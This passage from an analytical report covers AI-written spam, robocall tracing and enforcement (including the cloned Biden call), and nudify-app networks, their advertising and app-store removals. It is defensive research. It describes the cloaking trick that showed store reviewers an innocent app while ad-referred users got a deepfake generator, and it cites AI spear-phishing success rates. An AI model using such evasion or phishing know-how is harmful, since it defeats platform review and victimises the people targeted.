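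McCoy and colleagues used only Visa cards and ordered at irregular intervals, and sellers were learning to spot them, so some shops that refused their orders may still have been able to take payments. Their record also ends about eight months after the software campaign began. That is twice as long as spam took to recover from McColo, but it leaves out any recovery that came years later. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that payment pressure also worked against services that knock websites offline for a fee, so the effect was not limited to counterfeit goods.

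### What AI changed

Spammers first used generative AI to write their emails. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much spam AI now writes. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda, which supplied messages from February 2022 to April 2025.

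Nobody can be certain whether a person or a machine wrote a given email, so Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) uses detectors to estimate how much is AI-written. The researchers assumed that people wrote all email sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They counted any earlier message that a detector flagged as a false alarm, which gave them an error rate to allow for in later mail. They estimated that by April 2025 AI had written 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster writes to someone such as a finance director to ask for a transfer. The estimates come from the most precise of three detectors, and the researchers consider them conservative.

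They still depend on one company's mail, mostly sent to people in countries where English is widely spoken. The sample also contains only messages that Barracuda caught, so the true share is higher if AI-written spam evades filters more often. But people who use AI every day may have begun to write like it, which would make the detector raise more false alarms now than it did on mail from 2022.

The study counts messages, not senders, which is its main limitation for the dispute over small actors. If one spammer who sends half of all spam starts using a chatbot, the AI-written share rises to 50 percent. Thousands of newcomers using chatbots could produce the same figure.

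The text of the messages suggests that the spam trade changed little. AI-written emails were more formal than those written by people and had fewer mistakes, but they sounded no more urgent. Some were reworded copies of one another, apparently to test which version got past filters or won more clicks. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Hao said that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

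Some invented figures help to explain why. A spammer who pays $20 for an advertisement and sends it to a million people spends two thousandths of a cent per message on writing, so making the writing free hardly affects the decision to send it. At the other extreme, a fraudster who spends $10 worth of time on an email with a one in a hundred chance of stealing $50,000 has an expected gain of $500, so the cost of writing was no obstacle there either.

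Cheap writing matters most between these extremes. If a personalized email costs $10 to write and has a one in a hundred chance of yielding $500, the fraudster loses $5 on average and has no reason to send it. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, the fraudster makes $4.90 per email on average, and it becomes profitable to target people of modest means individually.

A recent experiment suggests that AI can do this work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails tailored to trick a particular recipient. Fully automated emails got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, and the software's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88 percent of cases. The paper calculates that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but only for large campaigns. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from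 2024, sorted 381 emails with 97.25 percent accuracy and no false alarms, so AI has made filtering cheaper as well.

AI could therefore change who sends targeted fraud, since one person can now do research and writing that used to take a team. But it could equally help established groups, which already have lists of victims, the means to send mail in bulk and a way to collect the money. There is evidence that more spam is AI-written and that it reads better. The claim that AI has brought in many new spammers is still a guess, because no one has counted spammers before and after chatbots arrived.

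### Abuse that needs no bank

The lesson about payments applies where an operator sells something to willing customers. Paid nudify apps, for example, often rely on app-store billing. Robocallers need phone carriers even when they sell nothing. In both cases, the effect of losing a supplier depends on how quickly the operator can find another.

Theft already fits less well. A fraudster who persuades a company to transfer money needs an account to receive it, but not a shop that could lose its licence to take card payments. The victims are also in a weaker position than the software manufacturer, which could buy its own product as evidence, had standing to complain and had the resources to keep complaining for months. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image usually has none of these advantages.

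Some abuse has no paying customers, so card networks can do nothing about it. For example, a pupil may use a free tool to make images of a classmate, or a government may fund its own campaign to spread false news abroad.

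## Robocalls: small phone companies that come and go

Robocallers need phone companies, and US rules require those companies to tell investigators where a suspicious call came from. The phone network is therefore one of the few places where investigators routinely trace anonymous abuse to a named business.

A robocall is a call that is autodialled or plays a prerecorded or artificial voice. Some are welcome, such as a notice that a school has closed. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most others unless the recipient has consented. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that the law's limits on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices.

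### How an illegal call reaches a phone

The caller's phone company, called the originating provider, puts the call onto the network. It usually passes the call to a second carrier, which may pass it to others before it reaches the recipient's phone company.

Many illegal calls start with small companies that carry calls over the internet. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), these companies often get by with few staff, rented servers, online sign-ups and a virtual office. One witness cited by the FCC described operations of a few dozen people, or even one or two, that mix robocalls with other business. Calls are also cheap. Fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, rounded up to the next full minute. Wholesale calls to US mobile phones now cost less than a cent a minute, and some providers bill in six-second steps.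 Even at a cent a minute, a million six-second calls billed this way would cost $1,000.

Callers can also display a false number, a practice called spoofing. The network's signalling systems do not check the number, because their designers assumed that only trusted companies would connect to them. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards that the FCC has enforced since June 2021, adds a check by having the originating provider attach a digital signature and a grade to each call. An A means that the provider knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the displayed number. A B means that it knows the customer but cannot vouch for the number, and a C means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

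The signature identifies the company that vouched for a call, but a correctly signed call can still be a scam. The scammer may be entitled to use the number he displays, or a careless provider may award an A without checking. In *Robocalls*, a study from the communications company Infobip, Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) judge the standards ineffective, partly because they cannot fully authenticate calls that come from abroad or cross older phone circuits. But Bercu, the head of the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* that getting a spoofed call through had become far harder since 2019. Both views may be right, since Bercu also reported that some callers had switched to real numbers, which they change constantly.

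The FCC also keeps the Robocall Mitigation Database, where every provider must file a plan for keeping illegal robocalls off its network. Other carriers may not take calls directly from a company that has not filed or that the FCC has removed, so removal can cut a company off from every US carrier at once.

The FCC has been less strict about admitting companies to the register. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why it should not remove them. The same month it adopted annual renewals, a filing fee and higher penalties for false information. In July 2026, Rupy listed vetting companies before they enter the register as an FCC proposal, not a rule.

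### Following a call back

USTelecom, a trade association of phone companies, leads the Industry Traceback Group, which the FCC has designated to trace suspicious calls. Each trace begins with a single call, which may be reported by an app that records robocalls, a bank whose number a scammer has faked on caller ID, or the police. The group starts with the recipient's phone company and works back towards the caller one company at a time, because each company knows only the companies it exchanged the call with.

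The trace is complete when it reaches the originating provider, which can look up its customer. It fails if a company ignores the request or, increasingly, replies that it cannot find the call on its network. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each link, and a trace could take months. Since January 2024 companies have had 24 hours to reply, and Bercu says traces now take hours or days.

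The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reported these figures to the FCC:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average hops per traceback | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Providers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Providers identified for the first time | 270 | 275 |
| Providers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
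| Completed traces after which the provider warned or dropped the caller | 84% | 69% |

The 714 providers appear to include every company that the group identifies along a call's path, even carriers that merely passed the call on, so not all of them are offenders.

The numbers give some idea of turnover. Of the 714 companies, 439 had come up in earlier traces. Even if all 439 were among the 699 companies that came up in 2023, the other 260, or 37 percent, did not come up again. Some of these probably stayed in business and escaped the group's attention, and others probably closed. Turnover seems to have risen in 2025, when the group identified 30 or more new providers a month, up from about 23 a month in 2024.

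Bercu describes networks of shell companies that get accounts with US carriers, send illegal calls until someone detects them, and reappear under another name.

The group also chooses which calls to trace, so its percentages are shares of tracebacks, not of calls. A trace of a campaign that made 70 million calls counts the same as a trace of one threat to a school. The group's priorities also change. In 2024 it traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes and warned that this number reflected its focus on them.

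In most completed traces, the originating provider takes some action against the caller, but the group counts warnings together with disconnections. A caller who loses one account can also open another elsewhere. In about 7 percent of completed traces in 2024, the provider said someone had hacked its customer's phone system or account, so the customer on file was another victim.

### Whether the callers are still abroad

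The foreign share of traces fell from about half in 2020 to under a tenth in 2025. This could mean that US carriers have become warier of foreign providers, or that the same people now call through American companies.

The figure doesn't resolve this, because a trace ends at a phone company, not a caller. Most of the new providers in 2025 had registered as American, according to TransNexus. The group has told the FCC that some companies claiming to be in the United States appear to be overseas, and Rupy repeats this in a footnote.

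SIM boxes distort the figure in the same direction, because the call starts on an American mobile network even if the person speaking is in a call centre abroad. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud* reports, as Rupy does, that criminals moved from foreign internet providers to these devices. If so, the same people are making the calls by a different route.

If a tenth of traces still end at a declared foreign company and foreign callers are behind four in nine of the rest, the foreign share is still one half. Nobody has published an estimate of how many American registrations are fronts, so a figure that high is possible but unproven. In Japan, police classed about 70 percent of fraud calls as international in 2024 and 80 percent in the first half of 2025, according to figures that Altwlkany and colleagues collected. This is evidence against a worldwide decline in cross-border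 fraud calls, though it doesn't show where the people who call Americans are.

Part of the change may be real progress, even if the callers never moved. Bercu says SIM boxes cost more than internet calls, so a caller who uses them has probably lost an easier route. Rupy reports that illegal calls through SIM boxes have also declined since the carriers formed a joint task force against them.

### Five billion calls about car warranties

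The largest case the FCC has brought involved a recording that said, "We've been trying to reach you concerning your car's extended warranty." According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023), a group of linked companies placed about 5.19 billion of these calls to 550 million phone numbers between January and March 2021, or about 58 million calls a day. The callers had no warranty to extend. Sellers of new service contracts paid them for each potential buyer they found. Recipients who pressed 2 to leave the calling list stayed on it.

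Telecompetitor's *Robocall Volume Shows Little Sign of Decreasing* reports that YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates there were 50 to 55 billion US robocalls in each of the past five years. That is around 13 billion a quarter, so the group's warranty calls would have been about two fifths of the total. The fraction is rough because the FCC worked from call records, while YouMail extrapolates from the calls its users receive.

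The callers were nominally ten companies, some of them in Panama and Hungary, but the FCC treated them as a single enterprise and named two key participants, Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones. US courts had banned Cox from telemarketing in 2013 and Jones in 2017. The offshore companies therefore hid two men whom US authorities had already taken to court but failed to stop.

In July 2022 the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters to the providers originating the calls, and none replied. The FCC also allowed other phone companies to refuse the traffic. Ohio's attorney general sued many of the same people and companies on 7 July, and on 21 July the FCC ordered every US provider to stop carrying the group's calls.

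Rupy told Congress that the letters and the order cut illegal warranty calls by 80 percent within 24 hours. The FCC order he cites gives a slower timetable, dating the 80 percent fall to 20 July, 13 days after Ohio sued and a day before the order to all carriers. An FCC commissioner described the same fall, from five million calls a day in June to one million a day a month later. Robokiller, another call-blocking company, counted nearly a billion warranty calls in June and fewer than seven million three months later.

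These sources give different starting points, since five million a day is about 150 million a month, less than a sixth of Robokiller's figure. But each shows a steep fall, and Robokiller's count indicates that it lasted at least three months. Spam, by contrast, had recovered most of its volume within about ten weeks of the McColo shutdown. This may be partly because McColo was a single supplier whose customers could look for another, whereas the FCC told every US carrier to refuse the same callers. The lawsuit, the letters and the permission to block came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

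The fine did not stop the calls. The FCC set it at $299,997,000, or $9,000 for each of 33,333 calls in a sample, and called it the largest in its history. The companies did not answer the notice or pay, and in September 2023 the FCC referred the case to the Department of Justice. The FCC has referred ten such unpaid fines since 2018. Neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any money in 2024 for violations of the robocall and spoofing provisions.

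### Fewer scam calls, more sales calls

The industry group USTelecom says that scam robocalls have fallen by more than 80 percent from their peak. But in 2025 Bercu, who is also a senior vice president of USTelecom, told Congress that scam robocalls were about 50 percent below their March 2021 peak, based on YouMail's data.

The total number of robocalls hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, going from 52.8 billion to 52.5 billion by YouMail's estimate. These totals include calls that people want, or at least expect. In May 2025, telemarketing made up 41 percent of robocalls, notifications 26 percent, payment reminders 19 percent and scams 14 percent, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Over 4.8 Billion Robocalls in May 2025*. Scam calls fell 22 percent during 2024 while telemarketing calls rose almost 26 percent, Telecompetitor reported. Because telemarketing is the much larger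 category, unwanted calls increased overall. They rose by more than 30 percent over the 18 months to July 2025, according to Digital IT News' *July Averaged 4.3 Billion Robocalls to U.S. Consumers, YouMail Reports*.

Scam calls and telemarketing are hard to tell apart. In February 2026, one campaign offering a $70,000 loan made an estimated 70 million calls from at least 50,000 numbers, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026). YouMail thought the campaign at least broke telemarketing rules and might be a scam. If callers switch from impersonating government offices to offering doubtful loans, the count of scam calls falls and the count of telemarketing calls rises, but the people who answer are not much better off.

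YouMail's estimates depend on people who chose to install a call-blocking app, and who may receive more unwanted calls than others. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which runs the national Do Not Call list, are an independent measure. According to the FTC's *DNC Data Book 2025* (2025), robocall complaints fell from 3.43 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.10 million in 2024, then rose by almost half to 1.60 million in 2025, still well below the 2021 total.

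Enforcement has repeatedly and sharply reduced one kind of call. Rupy credits it with a 50 percent fall in timeshare and holiday calls in 2017 and a 60 percent fall in health insurance calls in 2019, before the warranty case. Yet the total number of robocalls has stayed above 50 billion a year. Displacement would produce this pattern, but so would different callers happening to replace the ones who left. The number of calls also doesn't show changes in harm. Bercu says that fraudsters now make fewer calls and choose their targets better, often speaking to victims themselves, and that fraud losses rose by 25 to 30 percent in a year.

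### Whom the consent rules restrain

Rupy objects that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act burdens lawful callers while scammers ignore it, and he extends this objection to the right it gives recipients to sue. He says that such lawsuits and the complexity of the rules make it "perilous for businesses to communicate with consumers". Bercu's experience supports the claim about scammers. He says that most of the callers his group finds are criminals or other malicious actors whom fines do not deter, rather than "confused marketers".

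Their employers and clients have an interest in the outcome, because lawful callers and phone companies pay for compliance. The warranty case, which Rupy presents as a success, also weakens the argument. The FCC's order against the warranty callers rested largely on their calling without consent, and so on the statute that he says scammers disregard. The callers did disregard it, but it made their calls illegal whatever they were selling, which gave the FCC grounds to order other companies to stop carrying them.

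Consent rules also matter most for telemarketing robocalls, the category that is growing, because a telemarketer with a real product and address has reasons to obey them that a bank impersonator lacks. Telemarketing robocalls outnumbered scam robocalls by nearly three to one in May 2025. Rupy's argument is stronger against new duties that apply only to the caller. For example, the FCC proposed in 2024 requiring callers to disclose their use of AI voices, but a scammer pretending to be a victim's grandson will not announce that his voice is artificial.

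### The cloned Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like President Biden's. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, ordered the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The software was publicly available, according to the *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024).

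The FCC (2024) found that Kramer then hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used the services and equipment of Life Corp. Life Corp. used Lingo Telecom to put the calls onto the phone network. CyberScoop reported that recipients saw the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic official running a write-in campaign for Biden. Lingo gave the calls an A-level attestation, although the number belonged to someone who was not its customer.

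The number of calls is unclear even in this closely studied case. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) gives a total of about 10,000 for the campaign. The FCC said Lingo sent 2,000 of them, while the trade magazine *In Compliance* put Lingo's share at nearly 4,000.

The FCC warned Lingo in February 2024, proposed a $2 million fine in May and settled with the company for $1 million in August. The settlement requires Lingo to use independent records to check the identity and line of business of every customer and of every provider that sends it calls, according to the law firm Mintz's bulletin, *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024).

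Kramer has been harder to punish. The FCC fined him $6 million for spoofing in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), with one commissioner dissenting. He has refused to pay, and in December 2024 the FCC referred the debt to the Department of Justice.

New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted organising the calls but said he meant them as a warning about AI. He also argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply, because New Hampshire had held its primary in defiance of the national party and the vote was only a straw poll. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts.

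Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, also sued Kramer and the three companies. Their claims included one under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). The companies settled. Kramer never responded to the suit, and in November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. He told a reporter that he would not pay the $22,500, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

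Kramer was a small operator, but he was neither anonymous nor offshore, and he admitted what he had done. Even so, the regulator and the civil court got no money from him, while the phone company, Lingo, had a business to protect, so it paid and changed its procedures. Consent law also helped the voters who sued get settlements from companies, but it did not make Kramer pay. Neither the FCC nor the voters took action against whoever made the voice software. A developer could not easily have spotted the plan from a short recording, whereas Lingo could have checked whether its customer had the right to use Sullivan's number.

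### Counting AI voices

The Biden call shows that some illegal robocalls use AI voices, but the main statistics do not measure how often this happens. YouMail sorts robocalls by purpose, the Federal Trade Commission separates robocalls from live callers, and the Industry Traceback Group separates robocalls from live scams. None of these published breakdowns has a category for synthetic speech. Bercu told Congress that criminals were already using cheap AI voices that pause, laugh and apologise, but gave no number.

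AI may also make the existing categories less reliable. A person who talks to a responsive AI voice may well report a live caller, so a rise in complaints about live calls could come from more human scammers or from better software. The Industry Traceback Group's live-call traces more than doubled in 2024, but the group had chosen to trace more of them, so that increase does not show which explanation is right.

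Researchers could estimate the share from recordings, much as Hao and colleagues did with spam emails. Altwlkany and colleagues set up more than 100,000 phone numbers to attract robocalls, collected calls for nine months, and published 677 recordings. A detector could test such recordings for synthetic speech. The result would describe only the calls that reached those numbers. It would miss most of the targeted fraud in which a cloned voice is likely to do the most harm, because a scammer who imitates a relative calls that relative's family.

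## Nudify apps: many listings, few owners

No organisation traces nudify apps to their source as the Industry Traceback Group does for phone calls. Most public knowledge of the trade comes from journalists and campaigners who search the app stores, test what they find and read advertising records. They have counted hundreds of listings and thousands of advertisements, and when they could trace them, many led back to the same few companies.

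### How the trade makes money

Sellers reach customers through websites and through apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Many of the apps are free to download. After the user uploads a photograph, the app shows a blurred or limited result and charges to unlock the rest. One Android app charged from €6.99 a week to €169.99 for lifetime access, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*. Customers pay through the store, which keeps as much as 30 percent, according to Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies*.

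Most of the figures on apps come from the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of the Washington watchdog Campaign for Accountability. The group aims to hold large technology companies to account, so it looks for their failures. But it publishes its search terms and test methods, so readers can judge what its totals include.

Nudify websites bypass the app stores, but most still depend on large companies. In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis (2025) and the researcher Santiago Lakatos examined 85 of these sites and estimated that together they might earn up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and Google's sign-in service worked on 53. Some sites took card payments with the help of Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through a go-between.

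### What the $3.9 billion covers

The Tech Transparency Project published three counts of nudify apps in 2026. In January it found 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Mobile Marketing Reads reported in *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* that 38 apps were in both stores, so the 102 listings were for 64 different apps.

For the April count in *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, Tech Transparency Project staff typed seven search terms, including "undress" and "face swap", into each store and tested the top ten results. They uploaded AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist and asked each app to undress them or swap their faces onto naked bodies. In total, 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google Play could do so.

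For its October count, the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for a 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one account in each pair. It tested the first 15 results for each of 14 search terms. Together, the accounts could access 135 nudify apps, and each could download dozens, with or without parental controls. Such apps got through partly because the stores rely on developers' own descriptions to set age ratings, according to the group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026).

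Each report added up the apps' lifetime downloads and revenue, using estimates from AppMagic, an app market analysis firm. The January totals are those reported in Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*.

| 2026 report | What it found | Downloads | Revenue | Revenue per download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 64 apps (102 listings) | Over 700 million | Over $117 million | About $0.17 |
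| April | 38 listings | 483 million | Over $122 million | About $0.25 |
| October | 135 apps | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | About $0.71 |

Revenue in October was 32 times the April figure, too large an increase to reflect six months of growth. The increase more likely came from a change in the group's search terms. By October, both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", so the group found the apps under other terms, including "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". An app that ranks near the top for "AI photo editor" is probably a popular general tool that can also undress people.

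The apps average about 41 million downloads each, and the total equals roughly two thirds of the world's population, so most users presumably wanted to retouch holiday pictures or make harmless face swaps.

The $3.9 billion is therefore the most these apps could have earned from sexual images of real people. They would have earned $39 million if such images brought in 1 percent of the revenue, and $390 million if they brought in 10 percent. No one has published the actual percentage. The $3.9 billion also covers only these 135 apps, not websites, bots on messaging services or any apps that the searches missed.

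Sherman also misreads the total as money that Apple and Google made. It is an estimate of what the apps made, and a 30 percent cut for the stores would be about $1.2 billion. She names Grok as one of the apps behind the total, but the April report had excluded Grok because it refused the test requests.

The definition of a nudify app is also in dispute. The April report included apps that could show a woman "scantily clad", for example in a bikini. A Los Angeles company's chatbot refused a request for a topless picture but supplied one in a bikini, and the company replied that swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition. A company registered in Delaware said that Google had investigated its face-swapping app after the January report and cleared it. However, testers generally used only the free features, so they will have missed apps that undress people only for paying customers.

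A separate study suggests that this capability is common among ordinary face-swapping apps. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 such apps from the two stores. They found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes and another 16 refused only some attempts. The makers market these apps as harmless fun, and some may not have checked what else the apps would do.

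Several developers told the Tech Transparency Project that they hadn't known what their apps could produce. One in Tokyo, whose app sent users' requests to Grok, said he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings. A company in Istanbul said it had not known about the problem and had added safeguards. These claims can't be verified, but an outsider was able to find both developers and get them to change their products with one email. Other developers ignored the group's messages or had listed addresses that no longer worked.

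### One network behind 400 names

In November 2026, WIRED and the research group AI Forensics reported a more deliberate operation of more than 400 connected apps and websites. Many claimed to offer ordinary services; *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) lists language tutoring, workout coaching and pet photo editing.

After installation, the app contacts a server that determines whether it shows the service in its store listing or a generator of sexual deepfakes. The researchers found no fixed list of rules, but one trigger appeared to be clicking through from an explicit advertisement on Facebook or Instagram. A reviewer at Apple or Google who opens the app without coming from the advertisement may therefore see only the workout coach.

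Apple blamed the developers, saying the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later swapped the approved content for pornography and promoted it with pornographic ads on another company's platform. That account fits what the researchers found, but it also means that a single review before publication cannot catch this method.

The investigators traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited, which reportedly removed signs of its connection to the apps after an inquiry. In the two stores, the apps appeared to be fitness and language apps from many unrelated small developers, so a count of developer names would not have shown that they were connected. A count of apps advertised as nudify apps would have missed the whole network.

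The connections do not prove that one person or company owns everything. Several developers could rent the same hidden generator from one supplier, much as spam affiliates in 2010 sent customers to shops that an affiliate programme had built. A court needs to know which is true to decide whom to punish, but the difference matters less for stopping the abuse, because in both cases whoever runs the server decides what hundreds of apps show their users.

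Apps with the same owner can look unrelated to outsiders until someone finds a link between them, so the number of developer names is closer to an upper limit on the number of owners than to an estimate of it.

Not all nudify apps trace back to a few owners, however. The apps in the April report came from developers who gave locations in Armenia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Turkey, Vietnam, Japan and the United States, among others, and the Tech Transparency Project did not report that they shared owners. Some of these locations may be false, since one app in the project's July report gave the address of a package shop in Denmark. But the developers in Tokyo and Istanbul answered their email, so at least some of the developers are separate businesses. On this evidence, many independent companies sell general editing tools with poor filters, while the most deceptive apps are more likely to have a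 common owner or supplier.

Litigation gives some information about who owns the websites. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024, and by February 2026 the case covered 22 nudifiers. The city had served eight defendants, was still trying to serve another, and had settled with two (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Many owners conceal themselves, so the suit also included unnamed defendants, and the ratio of sites to owners is still unknown. Briver LLC, one of the two that settled, had allegedly run two sites. It agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*).

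### Who paid for the advertisements

Advertising records contain more information about ownership than the app stores do, at least in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state who paid for an advertisement and who benefited from it. Meta publishes this information in a searchable library.

The Tech Transparency Project used this library to study ads for AI apps that ran in the EU. It found 210 Facebook pages that named the same Chinese advertising agency, GatherOne, as advertiser and payer. The pages had run 30,800 ads for face-swapping and other AI apps. The group confirmed that apps promoted by 43 of the pages could nudify women, and those pages ran more than 7,600 of the ads. The true number may be higher, because the group could not test apps that had already been removed from the stores.

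A single enterprise was the payer behind all 210 pages, though they looked like the work of many separate people. One page, under a woman's name, had no followers and gave a fictitious town in New Hampshire as its location, while another was presented as a tempura restaurant. Some of the disclosures named GatherOne, and others named a Hong Kong company. Corporate records showed that both companies had the same controlling shareholder, and GatherOne confirmed that they were one enterprise.

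That payer, GatherOne, was an intermediary that places ads for clients, not the owner of the apps. Facebook and Instagram are unavailable in China, so Chinese firms that want foreign customers generally buy ads through one of 11 agencies that Meta has approved. The records don't show how many clients used these pages. There may have been many advertisers sharing one agency, a few using many pages each, or some of both.

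Meta knows who its approved agencies are. It removed many of the advertisements during the investigation. Of the 210 pages, 179 (85 percent) had run at least one advertisement that Meta took down for breaking its rules on sexual content. At least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. Meta removed one page's advertisement under its policy on child sexual exploitation, then allowed the same page to run 340 more.

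GatherOne told Bloomberg that it has a zero-tolerance policy on nonconsensual explicit material and would stop opening advertising accounts for nudifying and face-swapping services (Purnell, 2026, *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says*). Meta said it does not allow nudify apps and takes "aggressive steps" against them, and that advertisers who break its rules risk financial penalties and losing their accounts.

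The Tech Transparency Project suspects that Meta tolerates GatherOne because Chinese advertising is so valuable. Meta earned $18.4 billion from China in 2024, about 11 percent of its revenue. Reuters reported that internal documents attributed about 19 percent of the Chinese total to advertisements for scams, pornography and other banned content. Meta disputed the report's accuracy. These figures show that Meta has a financial reason to be lenient, but not that this reason determined how it treated GatherOne.

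Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, separately counted at least 11,336 advertisements on Meta's platforms since February 2026 for websites that promised to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual videos. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them but had not acted against the other 1,616. The removal rate does not measure how many people saw an advertisement before Meta removed it. Indicator says the advertisements reached millions of users.

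At least 5,909 of the advertisements, or 52 percent, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Meta could have found these by checking each new advertisement against the names it already had, which is much easier than identifying a new operator. Some advertisers would no doubt have come back under new names, but each change would have taken some effort.

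Meta told Indicator that it would review the advertisements and that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around its moderation. Such changes may explain the other 48 percent, but they are a weak explanation for advertisers who had not changed their names.

The two investigations seem to have looked at largely different advertisements, since only about 40 of those in Indicator's sample appeared to come from GatherOne, judging by similar names. Some advertisements may still be in both counts, so the counts should not be added together.

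An earlier case also involved many pages and few payers. Joy Timeline, the Hong Kong company that Meta sued in 2025, had run its advertisements through at least 135 Facebook pages, according to The Next Web (2026). The same article reports that in early 2025 Meta gave other technology companies more than 3,800 web addresses for nudify apps through an industry programme called Lantern. Those companies could have used this list as Meta could have used Indicator's.

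Some of the advertisements were themselves abusive, so they did harm whether or not anyone downloaded the app. In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that Meta had failed to detect 332 advertisements containing AI-generated sexual abuse material of children, some made from photographs of real children. The "vast majority" promoted AI apps made in China, according to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026).

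### What the stores did about it

Both stores prohibit nudify apps, and both removed apps after each investigation. But outsiders had to find those apps first.

| 2026 | What happened | Apple's response | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The Tech Transparency Project and CNBC report dozens of apps | Removes more than two dozen | Removes more than two dozen |
| April | The group and Bloomberg report more | Removes 15 | Removes 7 |
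| July | San Francisco demands the removal of 13 | Removes 3 of its 8 and contacts the developers of 4 more | Says it has already deleted hundreds |
| October | The group reports 135 apps open to a 13-year-old | Tightens its rules | Suspends apps and restricts search terms |
| November | WIRED and AI Forensics report the hidden network | Removes 19 | Removes some apps |

The July figures for Apple are from 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, and the November figure is from AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Comparing the 19 apps with the network of 400 does not give a removal rate for Apple's store, because the 400 include websites and apps on Google Play.

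The San Francisco letters gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers. American law often protects app stores from liability for what other people upload. The city tried to avoid that protection by focusing on how the stores process the payments and keep a share, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). In the letters, the city accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography, TechSpot reports. Google replied that it takes action against apps reported for breaking its rules.

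Nudify apps kept appearing. iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it* reported that, a month after the letters, Apple removed another nudify app that Meta had run ads for. Individual apps also came back. One that the Tech Transparency Project found through the GatherOne ads disappeared from Google Play, then returned with a mature rating that mentioned "partial nudity". The July report does not specify how long it was gone.

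Other developers made smaller changes to stay listed. Two Google Play apps that produced topless images in January produced only bikini images by April. The rating change and the bikini images are partial successes if the goal is preventing nude images of real people, but Google's rules also forbid apps that degrade people or claim to undress them.

No one has measured how long the total number of nudify apps takes to recover after removals, as Google did for spam after the McColo shutdown. The three counts cannot show this because the group searched for different terms each time. Measuring displacement would require repeating the same searches every week, from the same kinds of account, before and after a round of removals.

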